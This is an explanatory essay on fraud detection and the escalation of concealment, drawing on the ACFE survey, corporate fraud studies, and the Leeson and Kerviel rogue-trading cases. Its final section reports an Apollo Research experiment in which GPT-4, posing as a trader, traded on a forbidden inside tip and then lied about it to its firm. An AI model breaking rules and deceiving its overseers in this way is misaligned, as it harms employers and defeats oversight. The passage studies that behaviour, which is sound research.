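### What a constant risk of discovery would produce

Suppose that every fraud ran the same risk of discovery each month, however long it had already lasted. If the median is 12 months, half of the frauds survive the first year, half of the survivors get through the second, and so on. After *t* months, the share still hidden is

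(1/2)^(*t*/12)

This corresponds to a risk of about 5.6% a month. After six months, 71% of the frauds would still be hidden. After five years, (1/2)^5 of them, or about 3%, would still be hidden.

The survey has more frauds at both ends of the table. A third ended within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. In a survey of this size, 5% is about 120 frauds and 3% is about 75, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The differences in the middle of the table are harder to interpret because examiners seem to have rounded their answers. For example, the median was 12 months, but 56% of the frauds lasted 12 months or less, so examiners must have recorded at least 6% as lasting exactly a year.

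A mix of easily found and well-hidden frauds would explain the extra short and long cases, and the figures for rank allow a rough test. Employees committed 41% of the frauds, managers another 41%, and owners and executives 16%. If the monthly risk of detection is constant within each rank and matches that rank's median duration, the three groups combined have a median of just under 12 months, with 30% of frauds ending within six months and 5% lasting more than five years. The share lasting more than five years matches the survey almost exactly, but the share ending within six months is a little below the survey's 33%. Frauds within each rank presumably also vary in how easily they are found.

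In this calculation, owners and executives account for more than half of the frauds that last beyond five years. Easily detected frauds end first, so well-hidden ones make up a growing share of those that remain. As a result, the average monthly risk of discovery falls from about 6% at the start to 4% after five years, even though the risk has not fallen for any individual fraud.

The risk that a fraud is detected may also change as it ages. It may fall as a thief gets better at forging invoices, or as colleagues get used to an odd account and stop asking about it. It may rise for a trader with a growing loss, as it did for Leeson when he needed more and more cash from London. Researchers cannot tell from durations alone whether the risk changes in these ways or whether some frauds are simply easier to detect than others.

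### What exposed the frauds

ACFE also asked how each fraud first came to light.

| What exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
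| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Other methods account for the remaining 5%. Confessions were very rare, but two of the five insiders in the earlier cases, Iguchi and Adoboli, confessed.

Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so tips from employees exposed about 24% of all the frauds in the survey. Crundwell's case would probably count as one of these, since her stand-in took the bank records to the mayor. Such tips are valuable because the culprit does not control what these people say. In 89% of the cases the culprit took steps to conceal the fraud, most often by creating false paper documents. These may satisfy an auditor who checks the paperwork, but are less likely to convince a customer who knows what he paid.

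After adjusting ACFE's survey figures for how many organisations provide fraud training, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained ones to give a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE argues that training makes employees more likely to speak up, and reports that those at organisations with training were more than twice as likely to give such a tip, because 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained employees even if training had no effect.

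The three most common detection methods in the table all have a median duration of 12 months. ACFE concludes that active methods, such as surveillance, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as waiting for the police to call. That figure compares the 6 months for surveillance with the 24 months for law enforcement, and each of these methods exposed only 2% of the frauds.

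A shorter duration does not show that a detection method is quicker. If every fraud had a 3% risk each month that a colleague would report it and a 2% risk that an auditor would find it, the frauds reported by colleagues would last as long, on average, as those found by auditors, because all of them would face the same total risk each month. The medians in the survey differ, which suggests that the methods catch different kinds of fraud or that some methods only start to work after a fraud has run for a while. For instance, surveillance may mostly catch simple thefts, and the police may hear only about frauds that have already grown large.

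### Controls and shorter frauds

Nearly all of the controls that ACFE asked about were associated with shorter frauds. The median fraud lasted 8 months where the employer carried out surprise audits and 16 months where it did not. For management review the medians were 10 and 18 months, and for active monitoring of data they were 9 and 16. Only 27% of the organisations had compulsory leave or job rotation, and the median there was 8 months, compared with 12 at the others.

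These are correlations. Frauds at organisations with a code of conduct also lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 18 at those without one. A code of conduct does not itself detect false invoices, so much of this difference probably comes from other features of the organisations that have one.

Organisation size may explain some of the apparent effect of anti-fraud controls. Only 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees carried out surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones, and 24% had a hotline, compared with 85%. Organisations with one control also usually have several others. ACFE compares organisations with and without each control separately, so the apparent effect of one control may include the effects of others.

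The case that surprise audits shorten frauds is stronger than the case that a code of conduct does, because it is clear how the audits would work. Leeson's month-end entries, for example, would not have protected him from an audit on an unknown date. But the survey cannot show that an organisation without surprise audits would halve the length of its frauds by introducing them. To test this, a large company would have to choose at random which branches to audit without warning.

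### Who exposes frauds by companies

ACFE's examiners report frauds against an employer. Researchers have better data on frauds that large companies commit against their investors, because these often lead to lawsuits and news reports. The culprits in these investor frauds are usually managers who mislead outsiders about the company's finances, so the two kinds of fraud may come to light in different ways.

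For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only cases against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. To remove frivolous suits, they dropped cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, which they call frauds for convenience, although nearly all had settled without any admission of wrongdoing.

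They then read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for her warnings.

In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152:

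- Employees exposed 17%.
- Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. The researchers inferred some of these cases from unusual trading before the news broke.
- The media and the regulators of particular industries exposed 13% each.
- Auditors exposed 10.5%.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7%.
- Shareholders' lawyers exposed 3%.

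Financial analysts and a few others account for the rest. The people with a formal duty to check the accounts or police the market therefore exposed fewer than one in five frauds. Dyck and colleagues explain this partly by the effort of finding information, since an employee may learn about a fraud through ordinary work while a regulator has to look for it. Auditors do have access to inside information, but half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within months.

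Rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. American law lets a person who reports a fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had encouraged weak lawsuits. Without a reward, an employee has little to gain from reporting a fraud. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

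These shares come from one period and may have changed since. Auditors exposed 6% of the frauds before the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, and 24% after auditing standards became stricter.

### How often corporate fraud is detected

The 2009 study could not count frauds that nobody had caught. For that, researchers need the detection likelihood, the share of all frauds that come to light. If they knew it, they could work out how common fraud is:

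share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ detection likelihood

For example, if 3% of companies are caught committing fraud and the likelihood of detection is one-third, 9% are committing it. But nobody can observe the likelihood of detection directly.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how common corporate fraud is by using the fall of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen was Enron's auditor and collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in autumn 2001. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors. These companies then received much more scrutiny than others, because their new auditors did not want to inherit another Enron, and investors and journalists were looking for the next scandal.

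The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. These frauds began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred the managers who started them.

Suppose that 3% of the former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, but only 1% of the other companies. If both groups were equally likely to commit fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients, then 3% of the other companies must have committed fraud too, and normal scrutiny caught only one in three of them.

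The researchers made this comparison for four measures of fraud:

| Measure of fraud | Cases detected | Estimated detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Shareholder class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of the detection likelihood is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two measures, since new auditors were most likely to find problems of this sort.

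This result depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. The researchers checked eight measures for the years 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients had been more likely to do so. The result also depends on the assumption that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, which is almost certainly false. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the true detection likelihood is even lower than one-third. The same is true if the Enron scandal made people look harder at every company.

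The method could also err in the other direction and make detection look worse than it is. A nervous new auditor might have insisted on restating accounts that most auditors would have accepted, and the method would count those accounts as misconduct that normally escapes notice. This is a concern because restatements make up most of the cases behind the best estimate.

The extra scrutiny probably exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them a little sooner, fewer frauds should have emerged at the former Andersen clients afterwards, but the researchers found similar rates in both groups from 2004 to 2006.

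Dyck and colleagues estimated how common fraud is from the class actions. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies each year were committing a fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing this by 0.33, the estimated likelihood of detection, gives about 10%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. The estimate for class actions alone was 0.47, which would give about 7%. The researchers preferred the lower figure because class actions include matters such as price fixing, which a new auditor would probably not discover. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the likelihood of detection at one-quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. Both versions support the conclusion that most corporate fraud goes undetected, but the exact share is uncertain.

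Applying the one-in-three figure to employees who steal from their employers or hide trades from them would be a mistake. Far more outsiders watch a listed company's accounts than watch an employee's expense claims, which might make theft harder to detect. But the employer has a motive to look, because it loses its own money, and it can inspect all its own records. Nobody has a comparable estimate for frauds against employers.

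### What the missing frauds could change

ACFE's median duration of 12 months covers only frauds that were caught. About half of those ended within a year, so the share of all frauds caught within a year is about half the share that are ever caught. If employers eventually caught 80% of frauds, they would catch about 40% within a year. If they eventually caught only a third, they would catch about 17% within a year and never discover most frauds.

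The durations of the detected frauds cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because they would look the same whether or not other frauds are never found. The earlier calculation by rank fits the survey well, but would fit equally well if half of all frauds were impossible to detect.

The missing frauds may be short or long. Some may be a single theft from the petty cash that nobody noticed, and some thieves may stop after a year. Others may last more than a decade, as Iguchi's did. Some short frauds are also missing because managers stop them so early that no examiner or journalist hears of them.

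A new control can make a company safer but raise the average duration of its detected frauds. For example, a company might catch half of its frauds, each after six months, and never find the rest. If a better audit then catches the rest after three years each, the average rises from 6 months to 21, even though the company now catches every fraud. A manager who judged the audit by that average would conclude that it had failed.

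For the same reason, more tips might not expose the frauds that are still hidden, even though tips account for a high share of detections. Those may be frauds that no colleague or customer could notice, as when Iguchi ran the custody records himself. Finding them may take a method that few employers use, which would therefore rarely appear in a survey of past detections.

A company could estimate its own detection likelihood much as the Andersen study did. It could pick some accounts at random and examine them far more thoroughly than usual, for instance by confirming every balance with the bank or customer. If routine checks find fraud in 1% of accounts and the thorough examination finds it in 3%, the routine checks catch about a third of what the thorough one can find. The thorough examination would be expensive, and the true detection likelihood could be lower than this estimate because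 the examination would also miss some frauds.

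## Models and experiments on why concealment escalates

Large hidden losses often begin as small ones. *Accounting for Greed* (Krawiec, 2000), a law article about rogue traders, traces Leeson's losses to a clerk's mistake that reportedly cost £20,000, and Iguchi's to a bad trade that cost $50,000. A £20,000 loss that doubled sixteen times would exceed the £927 million that Barings lost.

Concealment may escalate partly because a trader who keeps doubling his bets to win back a loss will soon be making enormous ones. Other explanations are that he already faces punishment, that he makes excuses to himself, and that employers tolerate broken rules while profits last. These explanations are compatible, but none fits all five insiders.

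### Doubling after a loss

A gambler bets 1 on the toss of a fair coin. If he wins, he stops with a profit of 1. If he loses, he doubles his bet to 2, then 4, then 8, until he wins. After three losses he is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and winning the next bet of 8 puts him 1 ahead.

With unlimited money he would always win in the end. Suppose instead that he has 1,023, which pays for exactly ten bets, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. He loses everything only if he loses ten tosses in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. His average gain is

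(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0

Doubling turns a fair bet into a very likely small gain and a very unlikely large loss, but his expected gain is still zero. If he sets his winnings aside and keeps playing, his chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1,023/1,024)^*n*.

| Rounds played | Profit if he has survived | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9% |
| 250 | 250 | 22% |
| 710 | 710 | 50% |
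| 1,500 | 1,500 | 77% |

At one round per trading day, 710 rounds would take nearly three years. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli lasted about that long, but the match is a coincidence because the capital of 1,023 is invented. Doubling the capital would roughly double both the time until ruin and the size of the final loss. If an employer sends such a trader more money, the profits therefore last longer and the final loss is larger.

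The trader's record consists only of wins until the disaster, so a manager who didn't know his method would probably promote him. Ordinary risk measures would not help much. Value-at-risk is the loss that a position should not exceed on, say, 99% of occasions. Since a round of doubling loses money less than 0.1% of the time, its value-at-risk shows no loss. Expected shortfall, the average result in the worst 1% of cases, shows a loss of 99, less than a tenth of what the trader can lose. *Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article on the finance site Risk.net, argues that neither measure is enough to restrain a rogue trader.

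In a futures market, doubling means adding to a position as it loses. Suppose the trader at Harbour Trading buys ten contracts at 20,000, at $10 a point, and the index falls to 19,000. He has lost $100,000. If he buys ten more, he will break even if the index recovers 500 points, instead of 1,000. But if it falls another 1,000 points, he will have lost $300,000 instead of $200,000.

### Leeson's trades

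Brown and Steenbeek (2001), in *Doubling*, looked for this pattern in the Singapore futures market. Their first test used the market's total daily trading volume. If a very large trader was adding to a losing position, volume should have risen the day after he lost money, but not the day after he made money. Leeson was betting on a rise in the Nikkei and a fall in Japanese bond prices, so they measured how his bets had done each day by subtracting the return on bond futures from the return on Nikkei futures.

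The table converts their estimates into the number of extra Nikkei contracts traded the next day for each percentage point of gain or loss. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this large, in the same direction, if there were no real effect.

| Period | After a gain | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| July to October 1994 | −3,750 (p = 0.11) | +3,990 (p = 0.13) |
| November 1994 to the collapse | +3,250 (p = 0.12) | +4,410 (p = 0.01) |
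| The collapse to July 1995 | −60 (p = 0.49) | +2,520 (p = 0.03) |

Brown and Steenbeek consider the increase in trading volume after losses in Leeson's last months "strongly suggestive" of doubling, but the figures are less clear. The estimated increase for July to October 1994 was almost as large, though less certain, and those months are a poor baseline because trading through account 88888 peaked in September. In Leeson's last months, volume also seems to have risen after gains, as it would if people traded more after any big price move, and the Kobe earthquake caused several such moves in that period.

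The same test on Japanese bond futures found no sign of doubling. The researchers thought this market might depend on more than Leeson's trades. But his account 88888 made up 24% of Singapore's volume in these futures by November 1994, so his behaviour should have been fairly easy to see there.

The second test is more convincing because it used Leeson's own positions over the last month, which the Singapore inspectors had published. From 26 January 1995, his position grew as his losses grew, and the relationship was significant at the 1% level. A trader who bought steadily in a falling market would produce a similar pattern, since his position and losses would both grow over time. However, Leeson made his only sales, which were modest, when he was ahead.

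Leeson also described himself as a doubler. In a passage of his memoir that Brown and Steenbeek quote, he recalls that a rising market in July 1993 turned a loss of £6 million back into a profit. He was relieved, but the following Monday he had to use account 88888 again. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he recovered all his losses until October 1993. Judging by the table of rounds, a doubler should expect an early run of successes, and Leeson's may have taught him that he could always recover his losses by holding on.

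Doubling bets after losses explains less about how Leeson began. During 1993 his unauthorised positions served mainly to produce profits for other Barings accounts. Some of the hidden loss therefore came from keeping up his reputation as a profitable trader, which would have required further losses even in a calm market.

### Staying with a failing decision

People also put more into failing ventures outside gambling. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, an experiment with 240 business students. Each student played a manager funding research at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division got the first round of money, and others learned that a previous manager had chosen it. They then read that the division had done well or badly, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it.

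Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave between $8 million and $10 million. Only the combination of having made the first choice and seeing it do badly raised the amount much, which suggests that the students were trying to prove themselves right.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons with 365 people and found little evidence of escalation. But Sleesman and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research and found that, on average, people commit more to a failing project when they are responsible for starting it.

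Krawiec applies this research to a rogue trader's managers as well as to the trader. Barings had recruited, trained and promoted Leeson, so admitting that something was wrong with his profits would have meant admitting its own mistake. She adds that people are especially likely to persist when they can blame a failure on something outside their control, such as a market downturn. Leeson could blame the earthquake. But Staw's students allocated imaginary money and hid nothing, so the experiment applies more directly to the managers than to Leeson.

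### Kerviel was ahead

Loss-chasing might explain Kerviel's trades in the first half of 2007. His hidden short position grew about fivefold, to €28 billion, between late March and the end of June, and the bank later said he had an unrealised loss of €2.5 billion in June.

It does not explain what he did afterwards. By the end of December he had closed that position and a second one of similar size, with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. He therefore had no losses to recover in January 2008, when he built his largest position yet, €49 billion.

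A different finding about gamblers fits these months better. Krawiec cites experiments in which people took more risk with "house money" than with their own. Kerviel may have felt that he was playing with the €1.5 billion. He may also have become overconfident after winning two huge bets. Both explanations are guesses about his state of mind, but they predict larger bets after a gain, whereas doubling predicts larger bets after a loss.

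### When further losses cost the insider little

A trader who has hidden a large loss already faces dismissal and perhaps prison. A bigger loss may add little to his punishment, while winning the money back could save him. Suppose the trader at Harbour has hidden a $10 million loss, and the harm to him of being caught is 100. If the loss doubled, that harm would rise only to 110.

| What he does | Harbour's loss | His penalty |
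|---|---|---|
| Confesses now | $10 million | 100 |
| Bets $10 million at even odds and wins | None | 0 |
| Bets $10 million at even odds and loses | $20 million | 110 |
| Average result of the bet | $10 million | 55 |

The bet leaves Harbour no better off on average, but it nearly halves the trader's expected penalty. He would even prefer a bet with a 10% chance of success, because his expected penalty would be 99. Harbour's average loss would then be $18 million.

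The incentive disappears if the penalty grows in proportion to the loss. If losing $20 million carried a penalty of 200, an even bet would leave the trader's expected penalty at 100. But few courts could punish in proportion to losses of this size, and the sentences in the earlier cases were not proportional to the sums involved. Kerviel received five years, two of them suspended, for a loss of €4.9 billion, while Crundwell received almost twenty years for stealing $53.7 million. Different countries and offences explain some of the difference.

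Alternatively, Harbour could treat early confessions more leniently. If the trader lost only 40 by confessing, he would need a better than 64% chance of winning before the bet became attractive. But leniency also makes the first breach less frightening. A firm might limit this effect by reserving leniency for small losses that an employee reports within a few days.

This explanation fits Leeson in 1995 and Adoboli in the summer of 2011. It applies partly to Kerviel, because he would have lost his job if discovered, even while he was in profit. After hiding €30 billion, he had little more to fear from hiding €49 billion. But the table doesn't explain why he wanted the larger position. Leeson needed a win to avoid exposure, whereas Kerviel could have stopped buying futures in December, when he had only a profit to hide.

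The table also predicts that an insider with any chance of escape will keep quiet, but two of the five confessed. Adoboli was about to be caught, but Iguchi could still have sold $3.5 billion of securities to cover further losses. Years of concealment presumably wear people down, which the table doesn't account for.

Managers who discover a disastrous position could face the same temptation as the trader. Brown and Steenbeek note that the economists Edward Kane and Kimberly DeTrask suggested Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's bets and let him increase them as their only hope. The motive is coherent, but the evidence against the managers is mostly evidence of negligence.

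### Cressey's embezzlers

The American criminologist Donald Cressey wanted to know how an honest employee becomes an embezzler. For *Other People's Money* (1953) he interviewed more than a hundred prisoners and considered only those who had taken their jobs in good faith. He would propose an explanation, look for a prisoner whose story contradicted it, and revise it until he found no more exceptions. He first supposed that embezzlers had come to regard the practice as acceptable in their line of work. He gave this up when prisoners told him they had always known it was wrong.

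In the final version of Cressey's hypothesis, an embezzler has a money problem that he feels unable to tell anyone about, and he realises that his job would let him solve it in secret. Before he takes anything, he finds a way to describe the act, most often as borrowing, that lets him keep thinking of himself as trustworthy. Later writers shortened this to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, and called it the fraud triangle.

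Thefts may grow because the thief thinks of them as borrowing. Someone who means to repay $500 can use the same excuse to take another $500, and the excuse only becomes absurd when the total is far more than he could repay. By then he also has to hide what he has taken, which gives him a second problem to keep secret.

Critics have attacked both Cressey's method and his result. The sociologist W. S. Robinson pointed out in 1951 that a researcher who studies only cases in which something happened can learn what those cases have in common, but not what caused it. Many honest employees may also have secret debts, access to cash and a ready excuse. Cressey studied only convicted prisoners, who were recalling their thoughts from years before, so some of their excuses may have come after the thefts. Gwynn Nettler's *Embezzlement Without Problems* (1974), a study of six Canadian embezzlers, found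 that most had simply wanted the money and seen a chance to take it.

Leeson fits Cressey's description well. He had a loss he could not admit, controlled the records, and believed he would win the money back. Crundwell is more like Nettler's embezzlers. She spent the money on horses, and no secret debt is known to have started her thefts. If a wish for expensive horses counted as a pressure, almost any motive would, and the theory could never be wrong.

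### Small lies that grow

Cressey had to rely on memories, whereas Garrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, tried to observe dishonesty as it grew. They showed 80 people pictures of glass jars full of pennies and asked them to help a partner, who had a worse view, estimate the contents. In some rounds, the participant earned more at the partner's expense if the partner guessed too high. In other rounds, exaggeration benefited both people or only the partner.

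Participants exaggerated more as the rounds went on, but only when they stood to gain. The researchers scanned the brains of 25 of them. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review that summarises the experiment, reports that activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, declined as self-serving dishonesty continued. A larger decline from one round to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty in the round after that.

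The researchers interpret this to mean that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it. That would help explain why embezzlers like Crundwell steal more over time even when they have no losses to recover. But the participants were also learning that nobody challenged their exaggerations, and that alone could reasonably have made them bolder. The brain scans show a correlation in a small group, so they do not settle which explanation is right.

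Most people in such experiments also stop well short of the maximum. In a common version, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting certain numbers. According to *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, people lie in these games but tend to keep their reports believable, and only about 2.5% claim the highest payment regardless of what they rolled. One reason may be that they want to seem honest, even to themselves. Kerviel also kept his reported results believable, but to hide enormous bets, and someone who tells modest lies in a dice game would not necessarily behave modestly elsewhere.

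### Why firms tolerate broken rules

The explanations so far concern the insider, but Krawiec argues that a firm's managers also have reasons to allow some rogue trading. She distinguishes limits on how much risk a trader may take from limits on how much he may lose. Managers gain nothing from a hidden loss, but a successful trader who exceeds his risk limit earns money for the shareholders, his supervisor and everyone whose bonus depends on the desk.

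The trader's pay encourages him to break the limit. Banks typically paid traders 10% to 12% of their net profits. A trader with a 10% share who bets $10 million at even odds gains $1 million if he wins. If he loses, he gets no bonus and may lose his job, while the bank loses $10 million. Traders who win also attract less scrutiny, which lets them take more risk and keep winning. Leeson's career is an example.

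Changing how traders are paid is expensive. After heavy trading losses in 1994, the investment bank Salomon Brothers began paying employees up to half their earnings in shares they could not sell for five years. It soon lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and abandoned the plan. Krawiec concludes that managers deliberately tolerate some evasion of the rules because perfect control would cost more than it saved.

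Nine years later Krawiec, in *The Return of the Rogue*, compared Société Générale and Barings with other banks that had ignored warnings. The most striking case is the American firm Kidder Peabody, where Joseph Jett traded US government bonds. Traders can split such a bond into separate claims on each of its payments, and exchange the pieces for a whole bond again. The exchange creates no profit, just as swapping two ten-dollar notes for a twenty creates none.

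Kidder's software recorded a false profit as soon as Jett entered an exchange for a future date, then gradually removed it as the date approached. To keep his profits from vanishing, Jett had to enter larger exchanges with later dates. His deception would have had to grow even if the market had never moved, so it is not an example of doubling or of gambling for survival.

Jett reported more than $264 million of profit between 1991 and early 1994, when he had lost $74.7 million. Before he arrived, Kidder's highest annual profit from this kind of trading was $15 million, and he reported more than that in each of four months. Some of his orders were for more pieces of a bond than existed. Four former employees later said they had complained and been ignored. Jett and a group of shareholders claimed his supervisors had been complicit, which Kidder denied.

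Allied Irish Banks lost $691 million through John Rusnak, a currency trader in Baltimore. He stayed within his value-at-risk limit of $1.55 million on paper by supplying false figures for the calculation. When the back office had trouble confirming his trades, he and his supervisors told the staff that they did not understand the trades. In May 2002 a committee of directors at National Australia Bank discussed this case and decided that their own bank was safe because it used value-at-risk. But employees distrusted its value-at-risk figures and ignored them. In January 2004 the bank announced that four of its currency traders had lost A$360 million.

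These cases show that managers tolerated warnings when profits were high. They are weaker evidence that the managers made a deliberate calculation. At National Australia Bank the directors seem to have been mistaken about their controls, and at Société Générale most employees followed procedures that did not require them to ask why a trade was wrong. Krawiec also chose only banks that had suffered large losses, and other banks may have ignored similar signs without harm. She had described her original argument as preliminary and in need of testing. Her argument fits best where managers knew about a smaller breach, as when Kerviel's manager allowed him to take directional positions during the day.

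### Do banks make people dishonest?

Krawiec's argument implies that a trading firm's culture changes how its employees behave. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss paid $20, so someone willing to lie could claim up to $200. Before the tosses, half the employees answered questions about their work at the bank, and the other half about everyday matters such as television.

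Employees who had been thinking about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had been thinking about the bank reported 58.2%, consistent with misreporting about one in six losing tosses. People from other industries did not become less honest after thinking about their work. The researchers concluded that the bank's culture, and not simply the kind of people it hired, encouraged dishonesty.

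Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 768 bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant effect. They suggested that bank cultures differ. Cohn and his colleagues replied that most banks the new team approached had refused to take part, and that banks with nothing to fear would be the most willing to agree. Both points may be correct, and together they leave little support for a general claim about bankers, since the original result came from one bank.

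### A model of inspection

Even a firm that hates dishonesty has to decide how often to look for it. Suppose that a full check of one trader's records costs Harbour $10,000, and that a fraud nobody checks costs it $1 million. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 1% of traders are cheating, because 1% of $1 million is $10,000. In general the threshold is

share of traders cheating = cost of a check ÷ loss from an unchecked fraud

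The trader makes a similar calculation. If a fraud would bring him $100,000 and being caught would cost him $900,000, he gains on average by cheating unless the chance of a check is at least 10%:

chance of a check = gain from fraud ÷ (gain from fraud + penalty)

Neither Harbour nor the traders can settle on a fixed choice. If Harbour always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would be wasted, but if it never checked, everybody would cheat. They reach equilibrium when Harbour checks 10% of traders and 1% of traders cheat.

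Heavier penalties don't reduce cheating in this model. If the penalty rises to $1.9 million, Harbour needs to check only 5% of traders to deter them, so it cuts back on checks, and 1% of traders still cheat. Halving the cost of a check would work better, because Harbour would then start checking when only 0.5% were cheating.

Harbour could do much better by committing to check 11% of traders at random every year, whatever the checks find. No trader who believed this would cheat. The policy would cost an average of $1,100 per trader, compared with the $10,000 per trader that Harbour loses in the balanced outcome, either in checks or in undetected fraud. But if the policy worked, a manager looking for savings after a few years would see an expensive inspection that had never caught anyone.

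Krawiec's argument reduces the loss in the formula. If managers expect a typical rule-breaker to earn the firm $800,000 before he costs it $1 million, a fraud seems to cost only $200,000. They will not find checks worthwhile until 5% of traders are cheating. Managers may also misjudge where the cheating is. Société Générale's inspectors found that Kerviel's superiors had considered turbo warrants the desk's least risky product to run and had concentrated on other matters in late 2007.

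The model assumes that both sides know the costs and the chances, but managers at Barings believed that Leeson's business was almost free of risk and had no reason to calculate what checking him was worth. It also leaves out how awkward it is to check a colleague who is probably honest.

### What short games cannot show

All these experiments were much shorter and safer than the frauds. The coin tosses took minutes and offered at most $200. Participants in the dice games could misreport without any risk of detection, as *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports for its three experiments. An insider faces that risk every day and spends much of his effort managing it. Games without it can measure whether people are willing to lie, but not whether they can keep a lie going when an accountant asks for documents.

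The experiments may also have too few participants to include anyone able to sustain a long fraud. If one employee in a thousand were capable of hiding a fraud for years, a random sample of 128 would contain no such person 88% of the time. An average over such a sample mostly describes people who exaggerate a little when it is easy, so a bank cannot use it to learn whether its few most dangerous employees started out like everyone else and changed gradually, or were different from the beginning.

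It is also easier to stop cheating in the games than in a real fraud. A participant in the penny-jar experiment who felt guilty could give an honest estimate in the next round, and nobody would examine the earlier ones. If Leeson had started trading honestly at any point in 1994, he would still have had to hide the losses in account 88888 at the end of the month.

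## Experiments with AI models in simulated firms

Leeson broke his employer's rules and concealed it for two and a half years. An AI model could break a rule without concealing it. If it reports the violation in its next message, a manager can deal with the problem that day. If it gives a false account, it has concealed something, but perhaps only once. It would resemble Leeson or Crundwell only if it kept up the false account for months as new records and questions arrived.

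Researchers look for such behaviour by giving a model a job in an invented firm. The model reads emails and figures that the researchers have prepared, and replies with messages or commands, such as an order to buy shares. Software or another AI model simulates how the market and colleagues respond.

### A trader with an inside tip

In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave the job of a trader to GPT-4, a model from the American developer OpenAI. Manabat, in *Artificial Insider*, a law article on the risk of insider trading by AI systems, describes the set-up. GPT-4 managed a portfolio of shares for a financial firm. It could look up stocks, place trades and send messages to people at the company. The researchers then put it under pressure in three ways:

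- Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results.
- It looked for promising trades of low or medium risk and failed to find any.
- A colleague forecast a general fall in the market over the next quarter.

Another employee then passed on a tip, such as news of an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be very profitable, but the employee said this was not permitted.

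In some runs GPT-4 made the trade anyway. In the reasoning it wrote beforehand, it usually described the trade as unethical and illegal, weighed the risks, and found a justification. It then had to report the trade to the company, and it could give a false reason for it. When asked directly whether it had used inside information, it sometimes denied it.

GPT-4 broke a rule, hid this, and kept hiding it when asked one more question. But the lie covered a single trade, and nobody checked it against a bank statement a month later. The trade would also have made money for the firm, so GPT-4's behavior is closer to that of Adoboli, who said he was trying to earn profits for UBS, than to that of a thief like Crundwell.

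The experiment had all three parts of Cressey's fraud triangle. The researchers supplied the pressure and the opportunity, and GPT-4 wrote the rationalisation. The rationalisation may be less revealing than it looks, because the millions of human documents used to train such a model include many examples of people justifying themselves in this way. It also does not prove that the pressure caused the trade.

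Manabat points out that the researchers knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip themselves. A real bank would not know that a tip existed, and asking the model to explain its trades, or even asking outright about a tip, would not always reveal it. Société Générale had the same difficulty when it questioned Kerviel about his trades. A bank would do better to search the messages the model had received before the trade, provided it stored them where the model could not alter them.

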